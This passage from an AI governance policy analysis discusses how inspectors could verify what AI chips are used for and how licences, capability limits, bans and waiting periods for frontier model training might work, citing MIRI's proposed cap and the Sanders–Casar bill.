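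Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is being used for. Scher and colleagues propose combining records of chip sales with power readings, intelligence, inspections and reports from whistleblowers. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had built tamper-resistant ways to check what work each chip was doing.

Inspectors would begin by separating the training of new models from the use of old ones, but reinforcement learning blurs this line. In the earlier example, where a developer keeps one attempt in ten, generating attempts takes 20 of every 26 operations, so about 77% of the training computation would look like ordinary use. Inspectors would need to see whether the weights changed afterwards. That requires much closer access, which a government may fear will expose its secrets.

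Export controls can also work against an agreement. If China expects the United States to use chip limits to stay ahead, it has more reason to build its own chips, which American officials cannot track. Limits that both countries must obey would give China a better reason to let inspectors in.

### The five questions applied to permission rules

A licence with a compute threshold would miss the same small and distilled models that other frontier rules miss. MIRI's lower cap would cover more of them, and the Sanders–Casar ban would apply to any person or company, regardless of size. None of these measures can bind a developer in a country that refuses to take part.

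Licences, capability limits and bans can apply earlier than any other rules, even before training. They change the most important decision, whether to build or use a model at all. A waiting period changes only when a model is built or used, but it requires far less of the regulator.

Licensing officials, embedded evaluators or inspectors would do the checking. This work requires technical staff whom the companies also want to hire. If a law required permission but didn't fund enough staff, approvals would be either slow or careless.

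A working licence makes it easier to correct problems in time, since the developer has to fix them before it can continue. After an illegal training run, however, the forbidden model already exists. The Sanders–Casar bill would let officials order the model to be removed from the internet, modified or made inoperative, but the order would fully work only if they could find every copy.

A legislature that isn't ready to license training could start by licensing the internal use of new frontier models. The developer would have a model to test but would not yet have sold it or published its weights, so a refusal could still prevent its use. Officials could at first require a short list of checkable safeguards and a fixed waiting period, and extend the wait only if the developer failed to show that the safeguards worked.
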